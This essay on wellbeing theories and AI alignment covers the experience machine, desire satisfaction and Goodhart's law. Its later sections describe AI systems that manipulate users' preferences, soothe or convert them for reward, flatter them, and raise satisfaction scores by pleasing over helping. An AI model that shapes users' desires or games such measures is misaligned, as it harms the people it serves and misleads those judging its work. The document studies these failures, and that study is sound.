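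The survey offered only two answers, so nobody could say that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. According to the encyclopedia, this mistake severely undermines the study. But Rowland has a fairly good defence in a footnote. He had asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. He adds that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two answers. In that case, even if all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, only about eight of those who chose reality were too, which would leave about 65 of the 81, or 80%, who preferred the real life.

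Indifferent people might not choose each life equally often, though. Someone who thinks the lives are probably equally good may still pick the real one, because it might be better and they lose nothing by choosing it. People's explanations for their choices don't rule this out, since they often make up reasons to fit an answer they have already given.

### The freebie problem

Suppose someone is 95% sure that only experience matters. She should still choose a real life over an equally happy one based on illusion, because the real life offers the same pleasure plus a 5% chance of something else that matters. Weijers and Nicholls call this the freebie problem.

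Let *p* be her confidence that only experience matters, *x* the value of the experiences that both lives contain, and *y* the value that reality would add if it mattered. Then

expected value of the real life = *x* + (1 − *p*)*y*
expected value of the machine life = *x*.

Geist's student essay *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?* (2024) gives essentially the same calculation. On this calculation, the real life is the better choice whenever *p* is below 1, so everyone except a completely certain hedonist should choose it.

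The same problem arises for theories other than hedonism. Weijers and Nicholls imagine two lives with the same number of satisfied desires, one cheerful throughout and the other miserable. Even a committed desire theorist should choose the cheerful life, just in case feelings matter in themselves. If choices like this refuted theories, we could refute almost any theory of wellbeing by adding some other plausible good to one of two otherwise equal lives.

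This objection is serious for Rowland's study, because he asked what Boris should do, but less serious for Lin, who asks which life is better. People accept free raffle tickets without believing that they will win. Similarly, someone who is hedging should choose the real life but say, if asked, that the two lives are probably equal. Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life, preferring it and intuitively valuing it more highly are usually the same. That may be true of people hurrying through a survey, but someone who thinks about the question can distinguish choosing a life as a hedge from believing that it is better.

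Hedging should also produce only a weak preference. If the machine life contained extra pleasure *d*, someone who is hedging should switch to it once *d* exceeded (1 − *p*)*y*. At 95% confidence in hedonism, this threshold is a twentieth of the extra pleasure that someone certain that reality matters would require.

Weijers and Nicholls therefore want to bring back the trade-off. They would describe one person who lives very happily in a machine and another who is only slightly happy in reality, then ask people to rate from 1 to 10 how good each life is for the person living it. They don't settle how much happier the machine life needs to be. But Weijers's original Boris study had a large gap in pleasure, and 45% still chose reality. It seems unlikely that they were all nearly certain of hedonism and chose reality only out of caution.

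### Better for the person, or just better?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), suspect that our judgements about the two lives are partly moral. On the encyclopedia's account of their argument, life A is morally better because it contributes to the world and life B does not, and we mistake this for A's being better for the person who lives it.

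This is plausible for Crisp's example, in which A includes discoveries that presumably help other people. It works less well for the businessmen, since the deceived man may have done just as much for his family and customers as the other. We can also remove the contribution by imagining two hermits who help no one and spend forty years watching birds, one in a forest and the other, without knowing it, in a simulation. Many people will probably still think the first hermit had the better life, but by a smaller margin than in Crisp's example, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer may have explained part of the intuition.

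Silverstein, in *In Defense of Happiness*, adds two other kinds of value that we might confuse with wellbeing: a life's attractiveness, and its development of the abilities central to human nature. Life in a machine lacks both, but a life could lack both and still go well for the person living it. Silverstein doubts that we can separate our reactions to these failings from our judgments about wellbeing, and no change to the story would remove those reactions. The philosopher James Griffin insisted that he prefers reality because it would make his own life better, but Silverstein objects that he offers no argument for this.

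Thinking about someone we care about may help to separate how well a life goes for the person living it from how attractive or admirable it is. The blog post *confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) gives the example of a person whom others subtly mock without her realising it. People who care about her hope, for her sake, that this doesn't happen, so they seem to be concerned with her wellbeing. They may partly be reacting to the mockers' cruelty, as with the businessman's family, so the example isn't conclusive.

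### Where the intuition comes from

Silverstein also traces our attachment to reality to the happiness it usually brings. He relies on a theory of desire from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, according to which happiness gives rise even to our desires for things we want for their own sake. For example, a student who takes up philosophy because she enjoys it might carry on for a while even after the enjoyment stops. In the same way, we recoil from deception even in a story where it never hurts anyone.

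Silverstein thinks this supports hedonism as well as weakening an objection to it. He argues that if all our desires trace back to happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself. Lin rejects this step. Even if we have our values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, that wouldn't show that reproduction is the only good, or even that our belief in its value is more reliable than our other beliefs.

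Lin's reply seems right, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that intuitions formed in ordinary life may mislead us about very unusual cases. This is a fair worry about thought experiments involving tanks and electrodes, but a weaker objection to Kagan's example, because spouses do deceive each other and some people die without finding out.

### Must a benefit be felt?

Silverstein ends with a challenge from D. W. Haslett, who asks why something that makes no difference to our experiences would make us worse off. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) defends the experience requirement, according to which something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. On this view, the deception harmed the businessman only if it changed how his life felt.

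Bramble knows that many philosophers don't find this obvious, so he argues for it from death:

1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so after she is dead.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm us after we are dead.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences.

To support line 2, Bramble points to Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who became enormously famous after lonely lives in which hardly anyone appreciated their work. If later success could benefit them, he says, their lives would not have been so unfortunate, yet they still seem tragic. But someone who thinks that success and happiness both matter can say that fame made van Gogh's life a little better without making up for the misery. Bramble admits that, for this reason, the argument isn't decisive, though he can't see why benefits after death should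 always be slight.

One could also reject line 1 and say that a person must be alive to be harmed. Bramble asks why being alive should matter if being affected doesn't. This is hard to answer for anyone who thinks the deception harmed the businessman but nothing could harm him after his death. It isn't a problem for those who think slander can harm the dead.

*Confusing welfare and happiness* responds to a similar argument, that events outside a person's "veil of experience" have no effect on her life. The post distinguishes whether an event changes a person from whether it is bad for her. The mockery doesn't change its victim, but we can still ask whether it was bad for her. Bramble's feeling that such things don't "get to" a person may confuse these two questions. His argument from death is the better defence because it doesn't confuse them.

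Bramble doubts that the businessman's story is possible. Real affection shows in many small gestures, and he thinks no family could fake them for years. The man would miss some of the pleasures of love, even if he never worked out why, so a hedonist can agree that he was worse off. This may well be true of actual families, but Bramble has changed the example, in which the two lives felt the same, and his reply doesn't tell us what to think if they did.

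Bramble imagines a machine that calculates what you would have experienced outside it and gives you exactly those experiences. Connecting to it seems to him no worse than staying in reality. He accepts that not everyone will agree, and judging by Rowland's participants, most people probably wouldn't.

### Virtual worlds without the deception

Even if life A is better than life B, it doesn't follow that virtual worlds are bad for people. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are real. On his view, virtual objects are digital objects, made of data and computer processes, and someone who knows this isn't under an illusion. People in virtual worlds can make decisions, create things and get to know one another, so a life there can in principle be meaningful and good.

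Someone who accepts Chalmers's view can still object to the distinctive features of Nozick's machine. If the machine has programmed your experiences in advance, you only seem to write the novel. You also forget that you connected, so you are wrong about your whole situation, and you are alone. Bramble quotes Nozick calling it distressing that "you are alone in your particular illusion", and suggests that many people would happily connect to a shared machine with their friends. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes the victim as "imprisoned in a vat, alone forever, duped", but a virtual world needn't do any of this to its users.

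In his story, Rowland also told participants that in the machine they had felt as if they were making decisions and striving for goals, "although you didn't really do these things". They were therefore not judging virtual worlds in general, and Chalmers could agree that Boris should choose reality over this kind of machine.

His view doesn't imply that every virtual substitute is as good as the original. Someone who wants to climb Everest doesn't get what she wants by climbing a virtual mountain, however real that mountain is.

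### A friendship with a chatbot

Suppose Maria talks most evenings with a friend she met online, and Joan talks just as often with a chatbot. Over the years, they feel equally amused, understood and cared for. Suppose also that neither needs practical help from her companion, and the chatbot feels nothing for Joan. How chatbots actually affect their users is a separate question.

According to hedonism, the two friendships are equally good for Maria and Joan if their feelings match over their whole lives. Whether Joan knows she is talking to a chatbot matters only if it affects how she feels. Bramble would doubt that their feelings could match for long, but he conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated machine might make this possible. If it did, he would have to agree that Joan is no worse off.

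On desire theory, whether Joan's life is worse depends on what she wants. She gets what she wants if that is amusing company and she knows it comes from a chatbot, but not if she wants someone to care about her, even if she believes someone does. The encyclopedia mentions a variant on which believing you have what you want is enough, so a deceived Joan does as well as Maria. Most desire theorists reject this variant because they think desires must actually be satisfied.

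Most objective list theorists would probably say that friendship requires each friend to care about the other. If so, Joan lacks something that Maria has, even if she knows what the chatbot is and doesn't mind. If she mistakes it for a person, she also lacks knowledge of an important part of her life. But if she knows the truth, she differs from the deceived businessman, because nobody is deceiving her and her conversations really happen. If the alternative is having nobody to talk to, an objective list theorist can agree that the chatbot is good for her.

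Joan and Maria would give the same answers to any question about how they feel. A system that optimised those answers would have no reason to help Joan find a human friend, even if she would be better off with one.

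## Would satisfying people's preferences be a safer aim than making them happy?

If Joan wants a friend who cares about her, a system that aimed to give her what she wants would have a reason to help her find one, however happy she sounded after an evening with the chatbot. Most people want real friends and real achievements, so such a system would seem to gain little by deceiving them. Preference satisfaction therefore looks like a safer aim than happiness. It reduces the danger of deception, but a system could still satisfy people by changing what they want.

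### Wanting the real thing

How well satisfying people's preferences protects them from illusions depends on which preferences count. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes the Success Theory, a version of desire theory that counts all of a person's preferences about their own life. If a man strongly wants not to be deceived, on this theory deceiving him makes his life worse even if he never finds out. Another version, Preference-Hedonism, counts only his preferences about what he can notice by introspection, so a perfect deception does not make his life worse. A system meant to keep people out of the experience machine would have to follow something like the Success Theory, and check what has actually happened in their lives as well as what they believe.

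Preferences also seem a better guide than pleasure in some ordinary cases. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric but confused. A system that maximised his pleasure would have overridden that preference and drugged him.

Such a system has to find out what people want, and it usually infers this from their choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that AI researchers most often use for this, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice *c* is

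P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[U(*c*)]),

where E[U(*c*)] is the expected value of the choice to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose one option is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If β is 0 she chooses at random, if it is 1 she picks the better option 73% of the time, and if it is 5 she almost always does. The system observes her choices and works backwards to U.

The model treats people's mistakes as random, but many are systematic. For example, the framing of a choice affects what people pick, and they misjudge small probabilities. A woman who opens an app forty times a day and wishes she didn't would appear, under this model, to value it highly. Her choices alone also can't settle what she values. If we reverse the signs of both U and β, the formula gives the same probabilities, so her behaviour fits equally well with the hypothesis that she reliably picks what she likes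 least. That hypothesis is implausible, but a system needs an assumption from outside the data to rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result that even a bias towards simpler explanations isn't enough.

### People who want the machine

Suppose the system gets people's preferences right. Some people say they would welcome the experience machine, and on desire theory plugging in would be best for them unless it frustrated stronger desires. Bramble thinks this is a reason to doubt the theory, because we tend to feel that people who don't want contact with reality are making a mistake and would miss out on something, even if they fully understand their own preferences. Nozick intended his machine to count against desire theories as well as hedonism, for much the same reason.

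Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the experience machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theory. One of their objections closely resembles Nozick's. The other concerns whether someone who accepts desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. Someone who wants to write a great novel will probably fail, but if all she wanted was to be in the machine, she could easily get what she wanted. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, she seems to have a reason to replace her desire to write the novel with a desire to be in the machine.

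Bramble's objection depends on how many people share his reaction, and he gives no figures. Weijers's surveys suggest that many people don't share it. A desire theorist can also accept the conclusion. If a well-informed person wants the machine, and it frustrates nothing else she cares about, it isn't absurd to say that she is better off inside. In practice, a system that offered the machine only to people who already wanted it would leave most others alone.

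Lowe and Stenberg's question about forming new desires is more troubling, because anyone can acquire new desires.

### A craving with a guaranteed supply

Parfit's addictive drug is probably the clearest example of a desire that someone creates and then satisfies. In his thought experiment, someone who knows that you accept desire theory tells you he is about to make your life go better, and injects you with the drug. You then have a craving for it each morning, which becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and you always can. You spend the rest of each day as you do now.

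A theory is summative, in Parfit's terms, if it adds up a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones. You would rather not be an addict, but the drug costs you little beyond the bother of carrying it around, so this wish may be much weaker than the craving. If the craving has a strength of 10 each morning and the wish to be free of it has a strength of 3 each day, then over a year the injections add

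365 × 10 − 365 × 3 = 2,555

to your total. On a summative theory, the man with the syringe has done you a considerable favour. Parfit finds this implausible, and thinks one needn't be a hedonist to agree.

Parfit prefers theories that count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and you formed that preference with the morning cravings already in mind, so they don't count again. To support this, he compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living but contains a few small pleasures each day. If we add up satisfied daily desires, the endless life eventually comes out better, but he thinks he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he actually had.

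Milder versions of the craving are easy to produce. An app can get its users to care about keeping up a streak of daily visits. They may not enjoy the visits, since people can want things without liking them, but every day they have another desire that the app can satisfy.

### Desires that shrink to fit

A system could also raise satisfaction by removing desires, which may be harder to notice because the result looks like contentment. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which shrink or shift to fit what a person can get, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox hasn't decided to stop wanting grapes, and he would probably want them again if he could reach them.

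The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been poor often learn to want little and to be grateful for small mercies, so if we judge by satisfied desires, we may conclude that they are doing quite well. Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who have grown up expecting little education or control over their own lives. Both thought we should look instead at what people are able to do and be.

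This reasoning can be condescending. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that others are too quick to dismiss what disabled people say about their wellbeing as mere adaptation. Someone who gives up running after an injury and comes to love sailing has changed her preferences to fit her situation, but it would be odd to call that a loss of judgement.

But she could get the same score as someone whom a system has talked out of their hopes. Suppose Ruth has ten equally strong desires and has satisfied five of them. She has a garden and a job she likes, for example, but she hasn't finished her degree and has lost touch with her brother. A system could help her satisfy two more, persuade her to give up the five it can't easily satisfy, or create ten new cravings and satisfy them. The table compares these options under three ways of scoring.

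| What the system does | Share of desires satisfied | Number satisfied | Satisfied minus frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Helps her satisfy two more | 70% | 7 | 4 |
| Gets her to drop the five frustrated desires | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Creates ten cravings and supplies them | 75% | 15 | 10 |

Dropping the five unsatisfied desires raises the share from 50% to 100% without improving anything in the world. If we count satisfied desires instead, dropping the others gains nothing, but adding the cravings easily scores highest. If we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, dropping desires and adding cravings both score higher than helping her. Any formula that uses only these numbers will ignore how they came about.

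Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, describes an extreme case in which minor neurosurgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates her any more, but she loses any motivation to change things and becomes lethargic. Unlike the experience machine, which simulates a world to fit a person's desires, the desire machine changes her desires to fit the real world, so a desire theorist can't object that her satisfaction is an illusion.

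A desire theorist will find it hard to say what has gone wrong, because people's desires change all the time and often should. In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester considers judging a change by the desires a person had before it. By that standard almost every change is a mistake, because it makes her less likely to get what she used to want. It would also mean that we should never have given up our childhood ambitions. If we judge by her later desires instead, a desire to take up woodworking is better than a desire to go to Mars, because she is more likely to satisfy it. But then the best desires are for whatever is already happening, so she should enter the machine.

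Forrester's own solution is that satisfying a desire adds more to wellbeing the more its object is worth wanting. The machine would make someone want all the injustice in the world, and getting that wouldn't do her much good. What is worth wanting can differ between individuals (his dog may reasonably want dog food), but it doesn't depend only on what they want. This is probably right about the machine. But an AI system that followed it would need some way to judge what is worth wanting, and preference satisfaction was appealing largely because it avoided that question.

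### An incentive to change what people want

Developers could build something like a desire machine without intending to. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging good habits. So Alice keeps eating badly and feels fine about it. Carroll and colleagues stipulate that she is truly satisfied in the end, so better measurement wouldn't reveal a problem, even though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her request.

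They analyse such cases by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, the system takes an action *a* in state *s*, the world moves to a new state *s*′, and the system receives a reward R(*s*, *a*, *s*′). It learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward. The function R stays fixed throughout.

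Carroll and colleagues add θ to the standard model to represent the person's cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), so the same event can earn a different reward depending on the person's state of mind. The system's actions can also change θ, so the developer has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step, a decision the standard model hides.

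The obvious choice is the person's actual state of mind at each moment, since they are the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks do something close to this. Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if a system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still dislikes such content. Each later one scores +100, because by then he likes it. Over H steps, the total is

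−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

If leaving Bob alone scores zero, a system that plans at least three steps ahead scores higher by converting him. Over ten steps, it gains 800.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after changing. If the system can earn a higher average reward in the long run from the changed person than from the unchanged one, then changing them is the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead. This is because if changing someone loses *C* in reward once and then gains *g* at every step, the gains make up for the loss after *C*/*g* steps, however large *C* is.

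One response is to make systems short-sighted. This would protect Bob, but it wouldn't prevent clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a system has to plan further ahead to learn to avoid it. Another option is to ask people to judge the outcome at the end, after they have had time to reflect. That is worse for Bob, because his original objection is then ignored and the system is rewarded for converting him, even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. They see sycophancy, a system's unjustified agreement with its user, as one possible result.

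Alice and Bob are invented, so their cases can show only that these failures are possible, not how common they are. How much the failures matter depends partly on how well AI systems can influence people. Carroll and colleagues point out that advertisers, political campaigns and therapists already influence people deliberately, and that developers already train AI systems to increase engagement and purchases. Getting someone to click or buy differs from changing what she wants for years, but these practices make the premise of Bob's case less far-fetched, especially for a system that talks to the same person every evening.

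### Would better preferences solve the problem?

Desire theorists have long known that people's actual preferences can be poor guides to what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest possible age. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener but chooses to stay, with no real idea of what those other lives would be like. One of them might well be better for him. Many desire theorists therefore count only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts.

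Counting only informed preferences helps when a system works by misleading people. If it had persuaded Ruth to give up on her brother by falsely telling her that he never wanted to hear from her again, her informed preferences would still include seeing him. It does less for Parfit's addict, who can know everything about the drug and still crave it every morning. Informed preferences can also be bizarre or horrible. Parfit imagines someone who knows all the alternatives and would most like to cause other people as much pain as possible without getting caught. He notes that the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good by their informed desires, then rejected the idea and added that the desires must be "in harmony with reason". Like Forrester's solution, this addition requires a standard beyond what people want.

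Idealising preferences is also difficult in practice, because nobody can observe what Ruth would want if she were fully informed. An AI system would have to estimate it, and if she objected to the result, the system could attribute her objection to ignorance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, faces this difficulty on a much larger scale. Carroll and colleagues classify it as choosing one privileged θ by which to judge everything. They don't object to picking a θ that leads to good behaviour, but picking it requires a value judgement that can't be derived from their mathematics.

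People's preferences about their own preferences aren't a reliable guide to which desires a system should ignore. The addict would rather not have his craving, so ignoring unwanted desires would work in his case. But Parfit shows that this rule fails badly in the case of pain. Someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop, and would rather not have that desire, because without it she wouldn't be in pain. If we ignored her desire, we would have to say that the pain isn't bad for her.

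Parfit's global preferences avoid that absurdity and give the right answer about the drug, but only because he assumes that you would object to the addiction beforehand and regret it afterwards. If the drug also made you delighted to be an addict, you would have a global preference against it before the injection and for it afterwards. Parfit discusses a milder conflict, in which he would be mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home reading *King Lear*, and concludes that staying at home gives him the better evening. Comparing preferences this way is sensible for choosing how to spend an evening, but an AI system that followed the same rule would favour whichever future left the person most enthusiastic about it, and a persuasive system could produce that enthusiasm itself.

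Preferences about preferences are still worth knowing. A user who says "don't let me become dependent on this app" tells its developers something they couldn't learn from her clicks. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can rate a change in their preferences directly, instead of only rating what happens before and after it.

The most promising safeguard is probably to rule out changes that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. This would have protected Bob, and Alice too if she would have rejected the soothing. Few people would agree to Parfit's injections or to the desire machine. But the safeguard protects whatever preferences people start with, including adapted ones. A woman who has learned to expect little may see no reason to want more, and someone whose preferences a system has already changed may refuse to change them back. A system could also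 lead someone by small steps, each of which she endorses at the time, to a result she would have rejected at the outset.

A system that maximises people's initial preferences can harm them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie values while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns. They also adapt a case from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. To satisfy his original ambition, the system would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it while he was miserable.

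The strictest rule that Carroll and colleagues consider would allow a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The rule prevents a system from changing Bob to win his approval, but his preferences before and after the change conflict so completely that it permits the system only to do nothing. The rule could also block good teaching or therapy if a person's earlier self would object to the result.

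### Aiming to be a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think difficulties like these come from treating preferences as basic. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences vary with the situation and change over time. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, covers how a person should act on her preferences but not which ones are worth having. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI system should instead try to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. The two papers share an author, Micah Carroll, so they aren't independent support for each other.

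A good human assistant would probably remind Alice of her request when she asked for a burger, and might ask whether she had changed her mind. He wouldn't quietly influence her until she stopped worrying about her health. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that people generally help each other acceptably without a theory of how to weigh someone's past and future selves.

The proposal is appealing but still quite vague. People disagree about how firmly an assistant should hold someone to an old resolution, and even a standard they agreed on could be a bad one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their arguments as a broad research agenda and don't claim to have settled any of them. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which takes up their critique, current methods of fine-tuning language models on preferences still treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging,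 even within frameworks meant to allow for a plurality of values. To train a good assistant, a developer would need some way to reward the reminder about the burger, even if Alice would have rated an assistant that just ordered it higher.

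## Why does a happiness measure mislead once it becomes a target?

Ratings like Alice's might be a fair guide to how good an assistant is, as long as nobody trains assistants to earn them. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people use it to control things. Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

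Neither wording explains why this happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once. The happiness app that asks its users every evening how happy they were, from 0 to 10, could be subject to all four.

### Four ways for the score and happiness to come apart

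Regressional Goodhart needs no bad behaviour from anyone. Suppose a person's report *R* is their true happiness *H* plus some noise *N*, perhaps because they misjudged the day or tapped the wrong number. The app compares many possible activities. Across these activities, *H* and *N* are independent and normally distributed around zero, where zero stands for an ordinary evening. Then

E[*H* | *R* = *r*] = *r* × Var(*H*) / (Var(*H*) + Var(*N*)).

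If the noise varies as much as true happiness does, the fraction is one half, so an activity that the app picks for a report of +4 has an expected true value of +2, and the rest of the apparent gain is luck. If the noise had only a third of the variance of true happiness, the expected value would be +3. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect occurs with every inexact measure.

The effect is more dangerous when a system's estimates are less accurate for some options than for others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and estimates of their value are typically off by about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the estimates are typically off by about $100. The action with the highest estimate is then one of the bad five about nine times in ten. An app that compares a well-tested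 sleep routine with many untested tricks runs a similar risk.

Extremal Goodhart affects options far outside the range in which anyone has checked the measure. Suppose the app's records cover people who sleep between five and eight hours a night, and within that range each extra hour goes with a slightly higher answer. If the system fits a straight line to these records and chooses the amount of sleep with the highest predicted answer, it will recommend sleeping twenty-four hours a day. The relationship can also change at a definite point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. A scale that stops at 10 has a similar problem, since someone who already answers 10 cannot report a better day.

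Arbital gives a more exotic example, in which a very powerful system maximises smiles by filling the world with molecular smiley faces, which involve hardly any happiness. Smiles can increase in this way even though a system that made people truly happy would also produce more smiles than usual. So checking that a measure rises whenever happiness rises doesn't show that it is a safe target.

In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link between the measure and happiness. Happy people smile more, so an app with access to a phone's camera could estimate happiness from smiles fairly well. If it then prompted its users to smile, their smiles would no longer be evidence of how they felt. It could also influence users' answers directly by making 8 the default position of the slider. Even a helpful intervention can weaken the measure. Suppose good sleep makes people happier and also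 makes them more generous with their answers. Once the app has everyone sleeping well, everyone is better off, but the company can learn less about who is happy from the remaining differences between their answers. *Well Being Public Policy Needs More Theory* (2020) similarly warns governments that the regularities in wellbeing data are likely to change, so policymakers need some theory of what produces them.

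Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. If the app recommends whatever products go with high answers, a tea company can give free samples to users who are already cheerful, and the app will wrongly infer that the tea makes people happier. Incentives can also distort a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A manager whose bonus depends on her staff's happiness scores may ask them for tens, and hospitals and universities that reward satisfaction scores give their staff a similar incentive. The user who answers 8 to avoid ten minutes of advice does something similar on a small scale.

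### How hard can a system push?

Regressional Goodhart makes gains in happiness smaller but doesn't reverse them. If happiness and the error in reporting it have equal variances, pushing the report up to +8 still raises expected happiness to +4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. Among the highest-scoring options, the correlation between the measure and the goal approaches zero, but the goal keeps rising.

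This reassurance depends on how the noise relates to true happiness. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the two to be correlated, with covariance *c*, and the fraction becomes

(Var(*H*) + *c*) / (Var(*H*) + Var(*N*) + 2*c*).

They assume that happiness varies more than the noise, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. If Var(*H*) is 1, Var(*N*) is 4 and *c* is −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, and an option with a report of +4 has an expected true value of −1. This could happen if the tricks that most inflate people's answers also tend to make people less happy.

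The distribution of the errors also matters. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, it is most likely due to one extreme value. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined wealth of a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Height is light-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall.

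Suppose a system can choose among 10,000 messages to send its users. The messages' true effects on happiness are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 9,990 messages, the reported effect equals the true effect. The other ten contain a trick that adds 10 to the reported effect. This crudely imitates a heavy tail but behaves in much the same way. The table gives the average true effect of the messages the system keeps when it ranks them by reported effect.

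| Messages kept | If the ten trick messages have an average true effect of 0 | If they have an average true effect of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 100 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Top 10 | 0 | −2 |

Keeping the top 100 messages works well because about ninety of them really make people happier, but keeping only the top ten leaves only tricks. If the tricks are harmless, the selection achieves nothing. If they are harmful, users end up worse off than if the system had picked messages at random.

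*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises mathematical results on what happens when a measure is optimised hard. If the goal has a heavier tail than the measure's error, hard optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation first becomes useless and then does harm. In the worst cases, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The proofs, by Majka and El-Mhamdi and by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*), cover only particular families of distributions.

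El-Mhamdi and Hoang also roughly estimate how selective one can safely be. Suppose the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, which is far higher than anyone could expect from answers to happiness questions. If the errors are normally distributed, their formula suggests that higher scores remain informative until one is selecting about one option in 50 billion. If the errors are heavier-tailed, they advise against keeping less than the top 14%, or less than the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9. With such errors, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

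Heavier tails don't always make things worse, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Hard optimisation then drives the goal to its minimum, and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So a developer would also need to know which options have the large errors.

According to Maier and colleagues, harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimisation, because nobody can write down the true goal and find the breaking point in advance. Not knowing where that point is seems a good reason for caution, but weaker evidence that a given system will reach it. An answer on a scale from 0 to 10 can't be wrong by more than ten points, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but the pattern in the table can still occur. If honest messages typically move people's answers by a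 third of a point, a trick that moves them by a little over three points would be enough to produce it. A learned function that predicts happiness may not even have a limit on its errors, because its scores needn't have a maximum.

### Two levers

A system doesn't need noise or rare tricks to go wrong. It only needs a way of raising the score that is cheaper than helping. Suppose the app has ten units of effort and divides them between *x*, which improves the user's life, and *y*, which pleases her at the moment she answers. Both have diminishing returns. Pleasing is twice as effective at raising the report but does nothing for her otherwise:

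report = √*x* + 2√*y*
real gain = √*x*, with *x* + *y* = 10.

If the app puts all its effort into real improvement, the report and the real gain are both √10, or 3.16. Moving one unit to pleasing raises the report to 5, while the real gain falls only to 3. To maximise the report, the app keeps moving effort until a little more would raise the report equally whether it went to improvement or pleasing. That happens when 1/(2√*x*) = 1/√*y*, so *y* = 4*x*, which gives *x* = 2 and *y* = 8.

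| | All effort on real improvement | Effort that maximises the report |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 3.16 | 7.07 |
| Real gain | 3.16 | 1.41 |

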